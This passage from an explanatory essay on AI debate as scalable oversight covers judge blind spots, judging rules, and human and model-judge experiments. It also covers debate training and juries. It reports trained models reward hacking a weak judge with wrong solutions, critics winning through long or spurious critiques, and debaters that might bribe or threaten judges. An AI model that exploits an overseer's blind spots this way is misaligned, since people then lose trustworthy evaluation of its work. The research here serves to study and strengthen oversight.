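| Always wrong about weld 37 | Nothing, so he picks a weld at random | 1% of the time |
| Wrong about any weld 1% of the time, at random | Everything except when the next error will come | 1% of the time |

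Bob's ignorance doesn't protect Alice for long if he learns from many debates. If the same pipeline came up repeatedly, he could try a different weld each time and would find weld 37 after about 50 debates on average. With different pipelines, he could learn that the judge makes mistakes about welds in shadow, and look for a shadow in each new case. Random errors give him nothing to learn, because no choice of weld makes them more likely. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws the same distinction in a 2025 sketch of how a company might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It expects random errors to average out during training and worries only about systematic ones.

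Debate does no worse here than asking the judge about every weld, which would also lead to the conclusion that one is cracked. UK AISI treats debate as a practical substitute for a process too long to carry out, in which judges decide every path through the full tree of arguments. If systematic errors make that process give wrong answers, a debate that imitates it perfectly will give the same wrong answers.

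Alice can sometimes avoid an error too. Suppose she can choose which of two X-rays of the disputed weld to show, and the judge misreads two of the 200 images, which is still 1%. Bob can win only if both misread images show the same weld, which has a 1 in 199 chance if the errors fall at random. But if a weld really were cracked, the same choice would help Alice, because the judge would have to misread only one of its two images for her to win.

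### Why accuracy on ordinary questions is not enough

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to debate in front of a judge with unknown blind spots. The method assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions. Before the debate, Bob marks a set of questions no larger than that fraction. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own.

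With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite any set of errors of that size. In the weld example with ε = 1%, Bob can mark one weld, so Alice's true claim still loses. She would need an argument that holds despite any single error, such as one based on a majority of independent tests. The rule stops a false claim from winning through the judge's mistakes, but it also rejects true claims that depend on every leaf.

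Bob's list of marked questions could be far too long to write down. The post therefore borrows the method of cross-examination and freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. When a question comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject the judge's answer, and a random sample of other questions shows whether he rejects too many answers. The drawback is that Cliff must have thought about a great many questions in advance.

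It is harder to say which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose the judge gets only 100 of a million ordinary questions wrong. The judge is 99.99% accurate, but if those 100 are the ones about the welds in Alice's pipeline, every leaf verdict in her debate will be wrong. UK AISI warns that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that rarely come up otherwise. Researchers can see which questions the debaters reach, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of those correctly.

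In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε for questions without known answers. One response is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. Another is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second would at least produce a number, but it bases a safety limit on convenience.

### When facts hidden from the judge do no harm

A judge who has seen none of the 100 X-rays can still decide the debate correctly, provided that Bob has to name a weld and the judge can then read its X-ray. The judge doesn't need to see all the facts in advance when the debaters can reveal the piece in dispute and cannot fake it. Irving and colleagues state this condition for questions too large to show a judge, such as one about a huge photograph of the sky.

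They also built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel during the game. Suppose Alice says a certain point is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below that point. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and she reveals it.

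The judge can learn a lot from a game that reveals only one pixel, because neither player has to use it to prove a true claim. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he concedes that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult against people who knew the game, but they left formal tests to later work.

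The unrevealed coin from the first section is the limiting case. "The coin landed heads" is atomic, so the debaters can't break it into smaller claims for the judge to check. Bob can match any argument Alice makes for heads with the same argument for tails, so the judge can only guess.

When a debate can't settle a question, the honest answer is to say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They add that debate becomes useless if this argument succeeds for every question.

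#### What six pixels could prove

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge saw only a few pixels of each image. It was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained on random pixels from the pen stroke. With six such pixels, it recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit, the honest side won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

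The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates the effect of debate, because the task also became easier when the judge's choice narrowed from ten digits to the two that the debaters had named. The fairer comparison is with the 74.4% from the version where the judge still chose among all ten, a gain of 15 percentage points. That gain is still impressive, since an opponent chose half of the pixels to mislead the judge. The debates that produced the 88.9% were also demanding in one respect, since the liar won if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge.

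Many successful lies passed a 5 off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels in the pen stroke. An honest debater could have refuted "8" by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow it. In Hintikka's game, by contrast, the falsifier can always name a counterexample to a false "for every" claim.

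This small experiment is closer to the semantic game than most later experiments are. The debaters could not fake evidence, the judge stayed fixed, and a search program with full access to the judge chose the moves. The honest debater's losses therefore came mostly from the judge and the rules rather than from weak play.

### Judges who can hear only a few arguments

A judge may be able to check any fact but have time for only a few. Kovařík and Carey study this case with feature debates, in which a list of numbers called features describes the world. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on the revealed values, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

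If the answer depends on no more than N features, one debater can reveal all of them in N rounds without the opponent's help, so honest answers win. With one more feature, the debate can fail. Suppose Alice correctly claims that all ten parts of a machine work, and the judge initially gives each part an even chance of working. Alice reveals one working part per round, while Bob reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge gives Alice's claim a probability of 1 in 32 after five rounds and 1 in 2 after nine, and becomes certain only after the tenth. Kovařík and Carey show that if the features can take any value from 0 to 1, a debate that is one round too short can leave the judge certain of the wrong answer.

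Other questions can keep the judge undecided until the end. Suppose the debaters argue over whether the number of broken parts is odd. If the judge thinks each part is as likely to be broken as working, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed all ten. If the judge instead expects nearly every part to work, the judge switches from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the other each time a broken part is revealed.

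These failures come from a restriction that Hintikka's game doesn't have. In a feature debate, Alice has to show that each part works. In the semantic game, she can claim that they all do, and Bob has to name one that doesn't, so the judge checks only that part. The question about odd numbers also becomes easy if Alice may state the answer for each half of the machine and Bob picks the half to dispute. With 16 parts, four rounds are enough. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to be critical to the success of debate.

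A debater can also waste the judge's time. In one example from the literature, Bob reveals an unlikely problem, and Alice has to spend her next turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. The judge's estimate ends up the same as if both facts had stayed hidden. Bob could, for example, mention that the manufacturer recalled one of the parts, and Alice would have to explain that the owner has already replaced it. If the debate had just enough rounds to cover the facts that matter, this exchange leaves it one round short.

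#### When the evidence adds up

Kovařík and Carey get better results when each fact is independent evidence. Each debater then does best by presenting their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has five facts that multiply the odds in her favour by 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2. Bob has two that multiply the odds against her by 16 and 2.

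| Rounds | Odds for Alice | Judge's probability that she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 16 | 33% |
| 2 | 32 to 32 | 50% |
| 3 | 64 to 32 | 67% |
| 4 | 128 to 32 | 80% |
| 5 | 256 to 32 | 89% |

The full evidence supports Alice, but a judge who hears only one fact from each side will favour Bob. The error depends on how much evidence each side has left to present, so it shrinks as the debate goes on.

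The same arithmetic shows why a prejudiced judge is harder to correct. A judge who starts at 16 to 1 against Alice ends at 2 to 1 against her after all seven facts, and more rounds would not help because the debaters have no facts left to present. Kovařík and Carey propose modelling biased judges as having a wrong starting belief, but leave the analysis to future work.

A judge may also be able to take in only a small part of each fact at a time. Each argument then reveals the next binary digit of one feature, from most to least significant. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. After N rounds, the error is at most 1/2^k, where k is √N rounded down to a whole number. This is about 3% after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100. The guarantee holds because one debater can reveal the most important digits first, whatever the other does.

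All these judges calculate honestly. Kovařík and Carey warn that real debaters might find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge, or try bribes and threats. An empty threat can work as well as a real one if the judge believes it.

### Telling the judge how to decide

Judges also need a rule for turning a transcript into a verdict, and a bad rule can defeat honest debaters even when the judge makes no factual mistakes. "Side with whoever is more likely to be right" can be such a rule, though it sounds sensible. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice answers first, with 92, and is supposed to give the sum of each half of the list so that Bob can dispute one of them.

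If the judge knows that the first speaker usually takes the correct answer, Alice does better by saying nothing more, because the judge already trusts her and each further claim would give Bob something to attack. Bob can offer his own sums for the two halves, but the judge can't check those either. Even if Bob shows that one of her statements is false, the judge learns only that she made a mistake somewhere, and her total may still be right.

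Simple changes to the rule create new problems. If unanswered statements count as true, the last speaker has an advantage. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, both debaters have a reason to say as little as possible.

Hintikka's game doesn't have this problem, because a verifier who defends "there are two numbers such that" has to name them. The judge in the PSPACE theorem doesn't give an overall opinion either. In the debate about primes below 16, the judge ruled against Alice because 15 is not prime. That fact alone doesn't show how many primes there are below 16, so a judge who voted by overall opinion would have had little reason to change their mind.

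One reply is to make the verdict follow the structure of the argument. When no rounds are left, the judge goes by their best guess about the last claim. Earlier in the debate, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended any unchallenged statement in the rounds that remain. A challenge starts a shorter debate about only that statement, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. Alice then has to justify her total, because otherwise she will lose to an opponent who justifies theirs. Barnes and colleagues' experiments used rules of this kind. It is still an open question how much a judge should conclude from knowing that a claim could survive, say, five more rounds.

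Another reply keeps the honest opinion but removes the judge's reason to trust the first speaker. Designers can ask yes-or-no questions, assign the sides, and first train the debaters on human debates so that the debaters don't have to learn to argue well from verdicts alone. This approach is simpler and may be enough when a judge can follow the whole argument. For longer arguments, the structured rule looks better because it gives the judge the same role as the model in Hintikka's game.

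But people may find the structured rule hard to follow. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if even one point is refuted, and they worry that a judge may still believe that debater's other, more moving point. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The remedies Irving and colleagues suggest include training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and identifying questions that people can't judge reliably. They read the PSPACE theorem as showing that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, but whether people are above that threshold is an open question.

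### Experiments with readers who could not see the story

An experiment tests the analogy with Hintikka's game if the debaters look for their best moves and the judge can check the claim they end on. Many debate experiments instead measure whether arguments for a true answer persuade people more than arguments for a false one. This matters because the judge's vote trains the debaters, but a good result doesn't show that the honest side has a winning strategy.

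The main series of early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long stories. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. The 2023 study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read the story when the judge couldn't. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author of the study says the team hired half of New York University's debate team. The judges chose between two answers, so they would have been right 50% of the time by guessing. They did significantly better with two debaters than under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

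*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The strongest debaters used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each statement and kept the best. In interactive debates, the judge could ask questions after each round. Human judges did better than model judges under every set of rules. Carro and colleagues add that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

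In such experiments the debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see whether a quotation was genuine. A verified quotation works like a revealed pixel, so these results bear on the analogy. They show that a judge can still decide correctly when some facts are hidden, if the judge can see pieces of the evidence that nobody can fake. They are weaker evidence about debaters who reason better than the judge, because anyone with access to the story could have answered the questions.

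The 2024 study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested debate on tasks without a hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate on these tasks was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

### People and weaker models as judges in 2026

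Carro and colleagues tested debates in October 2026 in which the debaters had no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the technology under debate, for example that nobody had built a supersonic aircraft.

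The study had 507 human judges in five conditions, and the rise in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from only one of those conditions. The table compares that condition with consultancy and with four of the AI judges, which were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
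| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after a debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine percentage points above the consultancy group's, but the debate group started below chance, so some of its gain could be a return towards 50%. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence, so their confidence was a useful signal.

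Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so they had less to gain. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever Claude Sonnet 4 already believed as a judge. When the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%.

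Other studies have found broadly similar results. Elasky and colleagues (2026), whom Carro and colleagues cite, found on code and logic tasks that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the game, because Bob can't point to the false part of a claim if he is no better than the judge at recognising it. Rahman and colleagues (2025) ran debates about COVID-19 and climate change before judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Their human judges started out more accurate than those of Carro and colleagues and gained less. Unlike the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, their judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

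The experiments by Carro and colleagues mainly measure persuasion. The judges had no documents to look up, and the debaters couldn't prove a fact by revealing part of it. The statements were assigned in advance, so nobody searched for the false claims most likely to fool a judge. The researchers describe their results as evidence about average cases rather than the worst case. In the weld example, an average case would be Bob picking a weld at random.

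### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Training tests the worst case better, because it rewards debaters for finding the judge's blind spots. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed. It used the QuALITY stories and often assigned a debater the wrong answer to defend.

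In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model to solve maths problems for a weaker judge. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting mistakes in how the judge scores answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answers. In the baseline, it rewarded the solver, Alice, if it judged her solution correct. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, wrote a critique of the solution before the judge scored it. The same model played both Alice and Bob.

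Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the correct answers.

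Training with debate was also slower because its learning rate was a quarter as large, so the two methods are harder to compare after the same number of steps. But for tasks without an answer key, the stable accuracy matters more than the small gain at the peak, because nobody could tell when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, Alice fooled it sooner, but adding a round for her to answer Bob compensated for this.

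Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes stopped him from explaining a real flaw properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

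A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice became more accurate, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. They suspect that the maths problems were too easy for the model, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason.

As with weld 37, a Bob who learns in training to win by writing more or by inventing flaws has found a winning strategy in the judge's model instead of the real one.

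### Whether a jury can cover one judge's blind spots

Several judges can correct each other if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people judge the pipeline debate by majority vote, and each misreads one weld out of 100. If all three misread weld 37, Bob still wins every time. If each misreads a different weld, the majority is right about all 100, and Bob can't win. If each judge's misread weld is random and independent of the others, the chance that at least two judges misread the same weld is about 3%.

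According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also warn that jurors can share the same biases, in which case adding more jurors doesn't help.

Correlated errors are a serious problem for AI juries. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model err together when comparing answers, on a scale from 0 (independently) to 1 (always together). Juries of Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models scored about 0.7. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. These judges were not watching debates, but Kenton and colleagues' judge had the same weakness. Each of its verdicts averaged eight votes from one model, which reduces random errors but does not remove a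 preference for long critiques that all eight votes share.

Carro and colleagues tested juries on their own debates. When they combined the human judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved. Expanding AI juries from three members to seven made no reliable difference.

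Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries whose seven members had assigned personas and came from a mix of up to five AI models. Juries of seven identical models went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. In the identical juries, members who held the right answer against the majority gave it up more often than members with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in the mixed juries. The mixed juries differed in both model and persona, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped. The debaters never trained against any of these juries, so they had no chance to look for a mistake that most of the members share.
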